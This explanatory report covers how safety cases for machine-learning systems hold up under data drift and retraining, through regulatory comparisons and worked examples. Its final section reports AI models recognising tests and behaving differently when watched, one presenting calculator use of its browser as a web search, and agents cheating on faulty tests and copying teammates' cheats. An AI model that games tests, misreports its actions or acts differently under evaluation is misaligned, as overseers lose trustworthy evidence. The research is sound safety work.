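One of the paper's examples is a speech recogniser trained on adult voices. The safety case states this as context, so the team needs a monitor that recognises when a speaker is not an adult. If the recogniser controls a wheelchair lift and children start to use it, the team could make the lift ignore children's voices and give the children buttons instead. The evidence about adults would still apply, but the safety case would now need evidence that the monitor can tell children from adults.

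The team could also retrain the recogniser with children's voices. The paper does not take the example this far, but the work might divide as follows:

| AMLAS stage | What can stay | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hazards and limits for adult users | Look for hazards specific to children |
| Requirements | Required accuracy for adults | Set a required accuracy for children |
| Data | Checks on the adult recordings | Collect, label and check recordings of children |
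| Model learning | The design of the network | Retrain it and repeat the developers' tests |
| Verification | The adult test recordings | Test the new model on both groups |
| Deployment | Monitors unrelated to age | Replace the age monitor and test the whole lift |

The team can reuse the adult recordings but not the old results on them, because the retrained layers may produce different results even if the fixed layers process an adult voice exactly as before. Reusing the recordings mainly saves human work. If a test set as large as SMIRK's came from a real camera, labelling its 92,592 images at one minute each would take about 1,540 hours. A computer that processes ten images a second could rerun the test in under three hours.

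Test data also lose value with repeated use. If a retrained model fails and the team studies the failures, it can adapt the next model to those recordings. A good result on them is weaker evidence that the model will work for other speakers, so the team needs a supply of new test data even when conditions stay the same.

Transfer assurance is still only a concept. Picardi and colleagues say there is no guidance on when to collect new data, label subgroups separately or restrict the system's use. They also have no strategy yet for arguing that a partly retrained model is safe.

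### Evidence that a program can check

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022), by Cheng and colleagues, automates more of the impact assessment. It expresses each piece of evidence as a measured quantity or a logical formula, so a program can check whether the evidence still holds. Tags identify the subject of each part of the argument. After a change, an engineer runs a query to find the evidence that is no longer valid. The paper's example is moving a factory vehicle with a camera-based emergency brake to another shop floor.

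Suppose, with invented values, that the argument for the old floor contains these three pieces of evidence:

| Tag | Formula | Value on the old floor |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | The tests cover every light level on the floor | Tests cover 200 to 900 lux |
| Obstacles | The tests cover every type of obstacle on the floor | People, pallets and trolleys |
| Braking | The stopping distance is shorter than the detection range | 2 metres against 6 metres |

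The engineer enters the properties of the new floor and queries the argument. There are three possible outcomes:

- **All the evidence holds.** The new floor has light levels of 300 to 800 lux, the same obstacles and the same grip. The safety case only needs to record the new location.
- **The team can restore the evidence.** Some corners have only 150 lux, so the lighting formula fails. The team collects and tests images at that level, and the structure of the argument stays the same.
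- **The team has to rebuild the argument.** The new floor has a ramp, and the old argument never considered that the vehicle might roll backwards. No new test result can fill this gap until someone adds the missing claims.

The query can find only problems that have been expressed as formulas. If the new floor is polished and reflects the lamps, but no formula covers reflections, all the evidence will still appear to hold. The lighting formula above also doesn't account for how often each condition occurs. If dim corners made up 1% of the tests and now make up half of the vehicle's route, the formula still holds but the evidence is much weaker. Cheng and colleagues, whose method is a research prototype, acknowledge in a footnote that gaps in the argument may require rerunning tests.

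### Choosing a response

The amount of work depends heavily on how the developer responds to the change:

| Response | Old evidence that still applies | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permitted conditions | Results for the remaining conditions, weighted by their new shares | The system stays within the new limits |
| Add a safeguard | Results for the unchanged model on its own | The safeguard works, and the whole system is safe with it |
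| Recalibrate the model's threshold | Stored scores, from which engineers can recalculate error rates | The new threshold works on recent data and in the whole system |
| Retrain the model | Hazard analysis, requirements and checks on the old data | Test results for the new model, on old and new conditions |
| Withdraw the system | Evidence for any uses that continue | Stopping is safe |

For example, if SMIRK's developers exclude roadworks from its operational design domain, the remaining results for the woman and the child give a miss rate of about 0.5%. They need no new image tests if those results still represent the other roads, but they have to show that the car can avoid roadworks or recognise them in time.

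Retraining can also be limited to one part of the system. Nearly all of SMIRK's failures to detect the worker come from its outlier filter, a separate network. If the developers retrain only the filter, the detector's own test results remain valid, including its 0.18% miss rate without the filter. They need new tests only for the filter and for the two networks together.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, cites SMIRK as an example of connecting a safeguard in operation to a safety case. SMIRK also shows why a safeguard needs its own evidence. Adding the filter left the detector unchanged but changed the miss rate by a factor of almost 18, so a safety case that kept the old rate would have been wrong.

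Withdrawing a model requires the least new evidence about it, but is not always the safest response. If a hospital switches off a sepsis model, its staff have to find patients with sepsis by other means, which may work better or worse than the model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider taking a model offline a valid response, but prefer a safe update where people depend on the system being available.

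*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing robots, advises that minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to a robot's body, physical abilities, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. This distinction is difficult to apply to retraining, because a developer who adds 1% more data cannot know whether the change is minor until the tests are finished.

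### Newer ways to keep the argument current

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes a life cycle for the safety arguments of automated vehicles. In the paper's example, automated trucks drive between logistics centres but must not operate in heavy snow. A safety performance indicator tracks how often the trucks fail to recognise such snow. If the indicator breaches its threshold, engineers look for the cause and choose among several kinds of update.

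If the threshold rested on a wrong assumption, the engineers recalibrate it and keep the structure of the argument. Recalibration does not change the trucks, so it is appropriate only when the threshold was the problem. If the trucks do miss too much heavy snow, the engineers narrow the permitted conditions or change the sensors, and revise the argument to match. As with Waymo's construction zones, narrowing the conditions is awkward if the trucks cannot recognise the conditions they are supposed to avoid. One solution is to exclude moderate snow as well, so that a truck still stops if it mistakes heavy snow for moderate.

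The engineers may also find a flaw in the template used for the argument. In the example, the template includes a claim that a truck detects when it leaves its permitted conditions, but no claim that it then carries out a safe manoeuvre. Loba and colleagues add the missing claim and recommend correcting the template for future projects. They worked through this small example on paper and did not try the life cycle on real trucks.

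*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after a change. Each claim has an estimate of how much work it would take to replace its evidence, and the team sets priorities based on this estimate and on how critical the claim is to safety. Checks that take little work can run automatically, while people review the more complex claims.

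So far, the researchers have built only the part for use during design. When an engineer changes a formal specification, their tool reruns the mathematical checks and regenerates the matching part of the safety argument. They demonstrated it on an illustrative scenario of a robot inspecting a nuclear store, not on a robot in service. One check covered all 209 states in the model of the robot's safety controller, but no check could cover every image a camera might take. The researchers leave learned components to future work.

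In the release checks that Zhao proposes, each safety claim identifies the exact version of the model or data set it describes, so when one part changes, a program rechecks only that part and everything that depends on it. Zhao demonstrated this with a prototype and a walk-through of a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents, not with a live service.

The developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80% to 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95%. The program calculates a new accuracy of 92%, the average over all 10,000 documents. But users do not consult every document equally often, so 92% can overstate the accuracy of the documents they rely on. If 60% of their questions concern the new documents, the average weighted by use is only 86%.

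Later, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%, probably because users have started to ask about topics that the documents cover poorly. The policy requires a rate below 3% and triggers an automatic return to the previous version above 4%. The alert is useful because no file had changed to trigger the dependency check. The automatic return is harder to justify, because the older version may cover the new topics even less well.

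### Missed interactions, routine approvals and cost

To reuse part of a safety case, engineers need to know which parts of the system and the safety case affect each other. Kelly and McDermid concede that a diagram of the argument omits some of these links. For example, an analysis of how components fail may supply the numbers for a separate calculation of accident risk. If engineers update only the failure analysis, the risk calculation will be wrong, even though the diagram shows no connection between the two. Zhao's program can also miss such links because it follows only the dependencies that somebody has recorded.

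Developers can reuse data and requirements freely, but the best protection is to repeat every practical test on the complete new system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each new version with the previous one. The developer has to compare them for each group and situation, as well as overall, to catch a loss like the hypothetical one in the SMIRK example involving a child. This can still miss interactions that no test covers.

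Automation can also turn review into a formality. If a tool marks 100 elements for review after every change and only 5 are affected, an engineer who has correctly cleared dozens in a row may clear the affected ones too. More precise tools would help. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one method that sorts elements into those to reuse, recheck or revise, and another that still relies on manual inspection to remove false alarms.

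Zhao would require a signed expert judgement for properties that are hard to measure, which could block a release even if every automatic check passed. But an expert who must sign every week may stop reading closely. Neither Zhao nor Picardi and colleagues measured how often reviewers miss a claim that a change has made false, so it is unclear whether these safeguards are enough.

The main reason to reuse parts of a safety case is the difficulty of redoing all of it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that a complete new assessment is often impractical because it takes too much computing power or time, or because the original training data are unavailable. Evidence from operation is particularly hard to replace. Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 uses takes 30,000 failure-free uses. If the developer retrains monthly and every retraining resets the count, the system needs about 1,000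 failure-free uses a day to reach that total before the next version replaces it.

According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, current practice often either keeps all the old operating evidence or discards all of it. Their method gives this evidence partial weight, but does not yet cover changes to the system itself. Zheng and colleagues write that researchers still have to develop principled rules for how evidence should change after deployment. A developer who frequently retrains a model therefore has no established way to carry over part of the operating evidence, and has to rely more on tests before release.

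### What may run during the review?

Loba and colleagues hold that a deployed system should never be without a valid argument. No one can guarantee this, because drift can make a claim false long before anyone detects it, but the rule is still useful once the team knows about the problem. The operator then has to show that the remaining evidence is sufficient, or change how the system operates while the review continues.

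The reactor could keep running during the repair because the tests independently supported the 5-second limit. If a claim has lost support only in some conditions, the operator can exclude those conditions and keep running the system in the others. If the doubt concerns a severe hazard and the system cannot recognise when it arises, the operator may have to stop the system altogether.

The effect of delay can be measured in extra failures. If a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day and its failure rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, each day of unrestricted operation adds one failure on average, or 14 over a two-week review. If the operator introduces an effective restriction after one day, the expected number of extra failures falls to one, even if the review still takes two weeks.

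An operator can act this quickly only if a restricted mode, with its own evidence, is ready in advance. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case state what triggers a new assessment and under what conditions the case no longer holds. SMIRK's developers could specify before release that the car must avoid roadworks if the miss rate for any group exceeds 7%. They could also test SMIRK on the remaining roads as a separate domain, so that the smaller safety case is ready when they need it.

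A retrained model can run in the background during the review while the existing system stays in control under restrictions. Engineers can compare both models on the same recent inputs and look for negative flips, which are inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, before the new model makes any decisions. This comparison works well for testing pedestrian recognition in images but less well for testing driving, because a recording does not show how the driver behind would have reacted if the new model had braked earlier.

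## What do laws and standards require when the data change?

As of December 2026, most rules for products that contain AI require a new assessment when the maker changes the product in a way that could affect safety. Many also require the maker to monitor the product in use. But few rules require a new assessment when the production data change and the product stays the same, even though the safety case may no longer be valid.

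Laws and standards differ in whether the maker needs a safety case or something equivalent, whether it must monitor production data, what triggers a reassessment, and whether drift alone is enough to trigger one.

### Vehicle standards

Drift gets the most attention in voluntary standards. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) counts UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, among the first standards on AI and safety. Both require a safety case and use measurements from operation to check that it still holds. For a system that detects people, for example, an indicator could count the consecutive frames in which the system misses a person, with a limit of five. If the count exceeds the limit, engineers have to look for the cause and, if necessary, update the system. This applies whether the cause is a software fault or a change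 in the clothes people wear, so drift alone can trigger an investigation if an indicator measures its effect.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. It calls the circumstances that set off such a hazard "triggering conditions". Developers must argue before release that the remaining risk is acceptable, then watch for hazards they missed. Locherer and colleagues note that some hazards stay undiscovered during design and that drift creates new ones. Either kind is a reason to reopen the argument that the risk is acceptable.

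A carmaker can choose to follow none of these standards unless a law or a contract refers to them.

### The United Nations rules on automated driving

Safety cases for driverless cars are entering international law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that UN committees adopted one regulation on automated driving in June 2026 and established another. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

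Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026 as the starting date. But the United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July that gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Under that notice, it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation has no direct effect on national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of it.

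*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft Global Technical Regulation by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the regulation's "center of gravity". The draft also requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, with regular audits, throughout the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must monitor vehicles in service, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards.

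Drift can lead to a reassessment under these rules if it takes the car outside its operational design domain, which the maker must describe in terms of places, roads, weather, lighting and other traffic. But if construction workers become more common on roads where the car may already drive, the car stays within that domain, and only monitoring can reveal the problem. Much of the reporting also depends on harm. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, says that the thresholds include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. If a detector misses more pedestrians but they all get out of the way in time, neither threshold is met.

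According to UN News (2026), an automated driving system has to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Because this standard is relative, a system can still meet it when drift also makes people crash more often, as fog does. But a new style of road sign may confuse the model and hardly affect people, so the system could fall below the standard.

Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, an October 2026 paper by British officials lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. Another paper from that month, by the European Commission, tests possible safety performance indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision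 scored 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Indicators like these could reveal harmful drift before it causes injuries.

Japan has asked governments and companies how the rules should treat driving systems that consist of a single AI model. GlobalAutoRegs reports that retraining was one of the topics, and that respondents generally consider Regulation No. 185 applicable to such systems.

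The European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and in March the European Commission (2026) added technical specifications for automated valet parking. The approval rules require a safety management system and an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept. They also call for Commission rules on which data the manufacturer must report to the approval authority from vehicles in use. Monitoring lags behind the law. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment during use as still "conceptual, not yet operational", and presents an EU-funded project that is trying to build it.

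### The United States and Britain

US federal law does not require a safety case for driverless cars. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and continuous safety monitoring among the possible chapters. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, so a final version is unlikely before then.

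Makers must report certain incidents and recall vehicles that have a safety defect. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to renew the reporting requirement for three years in a shorter form that concentrates on safety-critical information. As Waymo's flood recall showed, a recall does not require a change to the product, because a defect can be present from the start. Drift could therefore lead to a recall if it exposed an unreasonable risk. But such a recall usually follows incidents, and the maker has no general duty to compare production data with its test data.

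In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government must monitor their general performance and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if it is no longer satisfied that a vehicle meets the legal test. That test concerns how the vehicle drives in its authorised places and circumstances, so drift could make a vehicle fail it even if the vehicle itself has not changed. The Act leaves the details of the evidence to regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

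### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence that a device is safe and effective, but it does not generally require the maker to present that evidence as a safety case. After clearance, the maker must get a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required a new review, makers would have a reason to leave outdated models in service.

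Predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022, are meant to solve this problem. They are voluntary. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that a plan includes the device maker's intended modifications, the methods for validating them, and a procedure for undoing an update that worsens performance. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then release updates that stay within the plan without a new submission.

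A plan covers changes the maker intends to make, and can include monitoring to help the maker decide when to retrain. A shift in a hospital's patients does not by itself require a new review. US makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, but have no general duty to track a model's accuracy in use. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how makers and hospitals should measure the performance of AI devices in practice, including how they should detect drift, but this request for comments created no new duties.

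Since June 2025, British makers have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale, but these rules cover devices in general. The expert group convened by the British regulator has gone further and proposed how to assess drift itself, in a report written by Rotalinti and colleagues. It would consider the drift's speed, size, cause and effects, and set two thresholds in advance, a lower one that triggers a warning and a higher one that requires action.

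A slow change over 5 to 10 years might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. A sudden large change in a system that diagnoses patients might justify suspending it immediately. The group expects a sudden, large drift caused by a new clinical guideline would usually lead to a model update. The thresholds apply whatever caused the drift, so they would also cover the scanner update that tripled the number of women recalled by an unchanged AI system. But the report is a consensus view and is not binding.

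Rotalinti and colleagues add that drift can cause an organisation to break other laws before it becomes a clinical danger. British data protection law, for example, requires organisations to use personal data fairly. If drift makes a model's outputs less accurate for one group of patients, using the model may become unfair to them.

### The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

The AI Act sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose models and makers of high-risk systems. Makers of high-risk systems need a risk management system, a quality management system and technical documentation. These contain much of the evidence for a safety case, but the Act does not require makers to connect it in a single argument. Locherer and colleagues recommend such an argument because it would help outside assessors find weak evidence.

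Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means the maker must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. If it does not, the maker must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The organisation that uses the system must also monitor it and tell the maker about risks. Drift can therefore create a duty to act even if nobody has changed the model.

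The Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product must pass before sale, only after a "substantial modification". It defines this as a change to the system after it goes on sale that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A change in the patients or the weather is not a change to the system, so on the most natural reading, drift alone does not require a new assessment.

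These duties do not yet apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the Act, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation applies earlier, from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning. Locherer and colleagues describe three routes: the assessor examines a sample of the product, examines each individual unit, or assesses the maker's quality system. The third route seems best suited to frequent retraining because the assessor checks the process that produces each new model, but it gives less direct evidence about any one model.

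The regulation also covers systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Locherer and colleagues say that neither the regulation nor the AI Act defines this term. It is therefore unclear whether a model that its maker retrains once a year should be treated like one that learns continuously. There may also be too few qualified assessors. When Locherer and colleagues wrote, both laws set requirements for AI safety components in machinery, but their account predates the Digital Omnibus.

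The Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification includes digital changes that the maker did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. If a factory vehicle's camera recognises people in dark overalls, and the factory switches to white ones that blend in with the walls, the vehicle becomes more dangerous even though nobody has modified it.

### One hospital under two sets of rules

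Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model warns of sepsis and its maker claims it finds at least 80% of cases. In tests, it found 90% of cases among patients under 75 and 70% among older ones. Three quarters of the sepsis patients in the tests were under 75, so it found 85% overall. A hospital that uses the model then takes over the patients of a nearby hospital for older people that has closed. Now 60% of its sepsis patients are 75 or older, and the model finds only 78% of cases there, below the claimed 80%.

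In the United States, the maker needs no new FDA review, with or without a predetermined change control plan, because the device has not changed. If the maker learns that a missed warning may have contributed to a death, it has to report the case. But sepsis often kills patients whose doctors recognised it, so the hospital may not suspect the model.

Under the AI Act, once its duties apply, the maker's monitoring should detect the fall, and the maker then has to decide whether the system still complies. It might warn the hospital, change the threshold or restrict the model's use. The drift itself doesn't require a new conformity assessment. The monitoring could miss the fall if the maker looks only at the average across hospitals. If 50 hospitals of equal size use the model, that average falls only from 85% to 84.9%.

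The maker then retrains the model with records from additional older patients. The new version finds 82% of cases among older patients but only 89% among younger ones. It finds about 85% of all cases at the affected hospital and about 87% at the others.

With a suitable change control plan, the maker can release the new version in the United States without another FDA review, provided the version meets the plan's limits. It passes if the plan only requires the overall figure to rise, but fails if the plan allows no age group to lose more than half a percentage point. The maker then has to go back to the FDA or improve the model. Checking such a strict limit also takes a lot of data. If the maker tests the two versions on different patients, it needs about 7,500 younger sepsis patients per version for a one-point loss to equal two standard errors. Testing both versions on the same records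 usually takes fewer patients.

The European Union has a similar rule. A retrained version is not a substantial modification if the original assessment covered the planned retraining and its limits. Otherwise, the maker needs a new conformity assessment if the change affects compliance.

The maker therefore faces the closest review when it repairs the model. Neither regulatory system required an outside body to reassess the model while it was missing 22% of cases at one hospital.

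### The gap between the two triggers

The table compares the rules. "Drift alone" means a change in production data while the product stays the same.

| Rules | Safety case required? | Monitoring in use required? | Main trigger for reassessment | Does drift alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | A claim no longer holds | Yes, if an indicator measures its effect |
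| ISO 21448 (voluntary) | An argument about remaining risk | Yes | A newly found hazard | Yes, if it reveals a hazard |
| UN rules on automated driving (No. 185 pending) | Yes | Yes | A change to the vehicle, or a problem found in service | Indirectly, through monitoring |
| US federal vehicle rules | No | Incident reports | A safety defect | Only if it exposes a defect |
| British Automated Vehicles Act (not fully in force) | Left to regulations | Yes, by the government | The vehicle no longer meets the legal test | Potentially |
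| FDA device rules | No, but similar evidence | Mainly incident reports | A significant change to the device | No |
| EU AI Act (from August 2028 for products) | No, but similar documents | Yes | A substantial modification | No, but the maker may have to act |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | No, but similar documents | Limited | A substantial modification | No |

Product changes are a convenient trigger for reassessment, because an inspector can check whether the maker asked for approval of each new version. Production data always change a little, so a law that required reassessment after every data change would apply every day.

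A rule about drift therefore needs a threshold. The law could require makers to state in advance which measurements would show that the evidence no longer applies, and what they will do if one crosses its limit. The British expert group's action threshold and the indicators in UL 4600 both work this way. For the sepsis model, a limit of 80% for each hospital would have triggered a review even though the model had not changed. The law would also have to specify who conducts the review, since a maker reviewing its own model has a reason to explain away the breach.

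### Flexibility or fresh approval?

Makers argue that frequent outside approval can make products less safe. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which supports the draft Global Technical Regulation overall, told NHTSA in February 2026 that long reviews would delay improvements and that extensive paperwork can "freeze specifications". It also argued that no country has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the draft requires, and that the draft sets no time limit for a decision. It wants makers to be allowed to adjust the operational design domain in small steps without full recertification, while regulators audit documents and concentrate on problems that appear after deployment.

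If the affected hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients a year, the retrained model finds 68 more of them than the old one, so delaying it for a six-month review would mean about 34 more missed cases there, plus others elsewhere. The Netherlands has proposed a way to avoid such delays for vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators would assess how a company manages its data, training, testing and monitoring, and would not have to issue a new approval for each model update.

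The argument for requiring new approval is that updates can introduce failures. The Waymo update that led its cars to pass stopped school buses had gone through the company's own process. The retrained sepsis model finds more cases overall, but at the other 49 hospitals it finds about 370 fewer a year among younger patients, if each hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients. A maker that looks only at the total has little reason to hold the update back, whereas an outside reviewer could ask whether the loss is acceptable. Small changes can also add up, so a service that adds a few streets each week may cover a very different area after two years, even though no single addition seemed to need new approval.

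The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, wants regulators to review less before deployment and rely more on oversight afterwards. But it also objects to the UN reporting thresholds as too broad and prefers those NHTSA already uses. Its objection to duplicate reports is reasonable, but if regulators do less before release, they need better data afterwards, including data on events that happen before anyone is hurt.

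Plans approved in advance seem the best compromise for retraining, provided that they set limits for each important group and assess small changes by their combined effect. An outside reviewer examines the limits once, and the maker can then release updates quickly within them. Before the retraining, neither such a plan nor fresh approval of every update would have helped the older patients, because there was no update to approve. To protect them, the plan would also need to specify how much the patient population can change before the maker has to act.

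## Do safety cases for general-purpose AI models face the same problem?

Yes, and in some ways the problem is worse. People use general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer medical questions, write software and operate other programs, so nobody can list all the conditions these models will meet. Their behaviour also depends heavily on the text they receive, so a new tool or a message from another AI can change what a model does even though the model stays the same. Measurements from ChatGPT suggest that gradual drift in ordinary conversations has a moderate effect, while new kinds of use can have a much larger one.

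### What counts as production data

For SMIRK, production data are camera images and radar signals. For a general-purpose model, they are everything the model processes in use:

- prompts, including users' questions and the standing instructions that a company adds when it builds a product on the model
- documents that the system retrieves, such as web pages or a company's files
- results from tools, such as the output of a program the model has run
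- messages from other AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools)
- attacks, which are inputs that somebody has designed to make the model misbehave

According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, prompts, retrieved documents and tools shape behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess a model's safety separately from the system around it. The mix of prompts, documents and tools also keeps changing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the seasons among the causes.

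SMIRK's operational design domain can be stated in a few lines. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, because a developer can forbid certain uses but cannot stop people from trying them. It also has no settled operational profile, so nobody can reliably estimate the shares *p*ₖ in the formula for the overall failure rate.

A company that builds a product on the model can restore some of these limits. *A Structured Approach* gives the example of a claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. It also describes a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between the AI and a human was 2.8%, compared with 3.0% between two humans. If these figures are percentages of bids, they differ by less than half a bid. Even in this narrow use, the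 data can change, because suppliers who learn that an AI reads their bids may start to write for it. The synthetic bids would not show how the model responds to bids written this way.

### Arguments that the model lacks a dangerous ability

An inability argument claims that a model cannot cause serious harm, however people use it. The evidence usually comes from tests in which experts try and fail to get the model to complete a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network. But they test it with particular tools, instructions and amounts of computing time.

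Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and the model completes each step 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task 0.6% of the time. A software company then releases a tool that helps the model check its work, which raises the success rate to 90% for each step and 35% for the whole task. The numbers are invented, but they show how a moderate improvement in each step can defeat an inability argument without any change to the model.

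The developer may not know whether the new tool has made the claim false, but the old tests no longer support it. Users may also find instructions that reveal an ability the testers missed. In that case the claim was false from the start, just as a claim that Waymo's cars could handle floods would have been.

Inability arguments are less sensitive to how often people attempt harm, because if a model really cannot complete a task, it matters little how many people ask it to.

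### Arguments that the safeguards are sufficient

In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause serious harm but claims that other measures prevent it, such as filters that block harmful requests, limits on tools, and people who investigate suspicious use. This argument does depend on how often people attempt harm and how they do it.

If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, as measured in tests, and the model receives 1,000 such requests a day, about 10 get through. If the number of harmful requests rises to 5,000, about 50 get through, although the filter works as well as before. Now suppose the number stays at 1,000, but half of the requests use a new method that the filter misses 20% of the time. The total rises from 10 to about 105, yet the developer could rerun the original test and still measure a miss rate of 1%.

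| Change in use, with the same model | Inability argument | Safeguard argument |
|---|---|---|
| More people attempt harm | Mostly unaffected | More attempts get through |
| A new tool becomes available | The model may gain the ability | The safeguards may not cover the tool |
| Attackers find a new method | Affected if it reveals an ability the tests missed | The safeguards may miss it |

Because attackers seek out weak spots, a 1% average over many methods says little about the risk from the worst one.

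### How well tests match real traffic

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They first asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a typical test name often made the tests recognisable.

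This shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they behave differently in them. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 acted as its developers intended, however, the model explicitly reasoned in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. This reasoning was sometimes judged to have affected its decisions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a better result for the language model Beam, which mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in real use, except in a test of its resistance to attacks. But the report warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

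Conventional tests also failed to predict how the rates of bad outputs changed in real use. OpenAI's conventional tests include difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of extremist content in real traffic rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses, but neither model produced any in the tests. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate in tests for "violent wrongdoing" more than doubled, while the rate in real traffic fell by almost half. In the 13 cases where a rate in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction correctly 7 times, about as often as chance would.

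In a more realistic test, the researchers took recent conversations with the old model and had the new model write the next response. This method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the same 13 cases. It predicted exact rates less well, and for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

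Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service. Changes in the conversations themselves accounted for an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. In another experiment, estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent conversations. Data about two years old therefore still gave useful estimates of common misbehaviour.

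These results are encouraging for ordinary chat, but a factor of 2.5 is enough to invalidate a claim with a safety margin of two. The results exclude business customers, conversations with file attachments, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Williams and colleagues warn that they do not show robustness to a sudden change in what models can do. The method also cannot reliably find very rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1 of 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

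Misbehaviour rates also changed while a model was in service, and for the typical category they varied more within one deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Users may have caused some of this, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during the same periods, so it is unclear how much was due to drift.

### Agents that copy each other

Tests usually examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly have agents work in teams, where each agent's output becomes part of the others' production data. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how this affects cheating by running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault.

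With GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model tested, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stayed the same.

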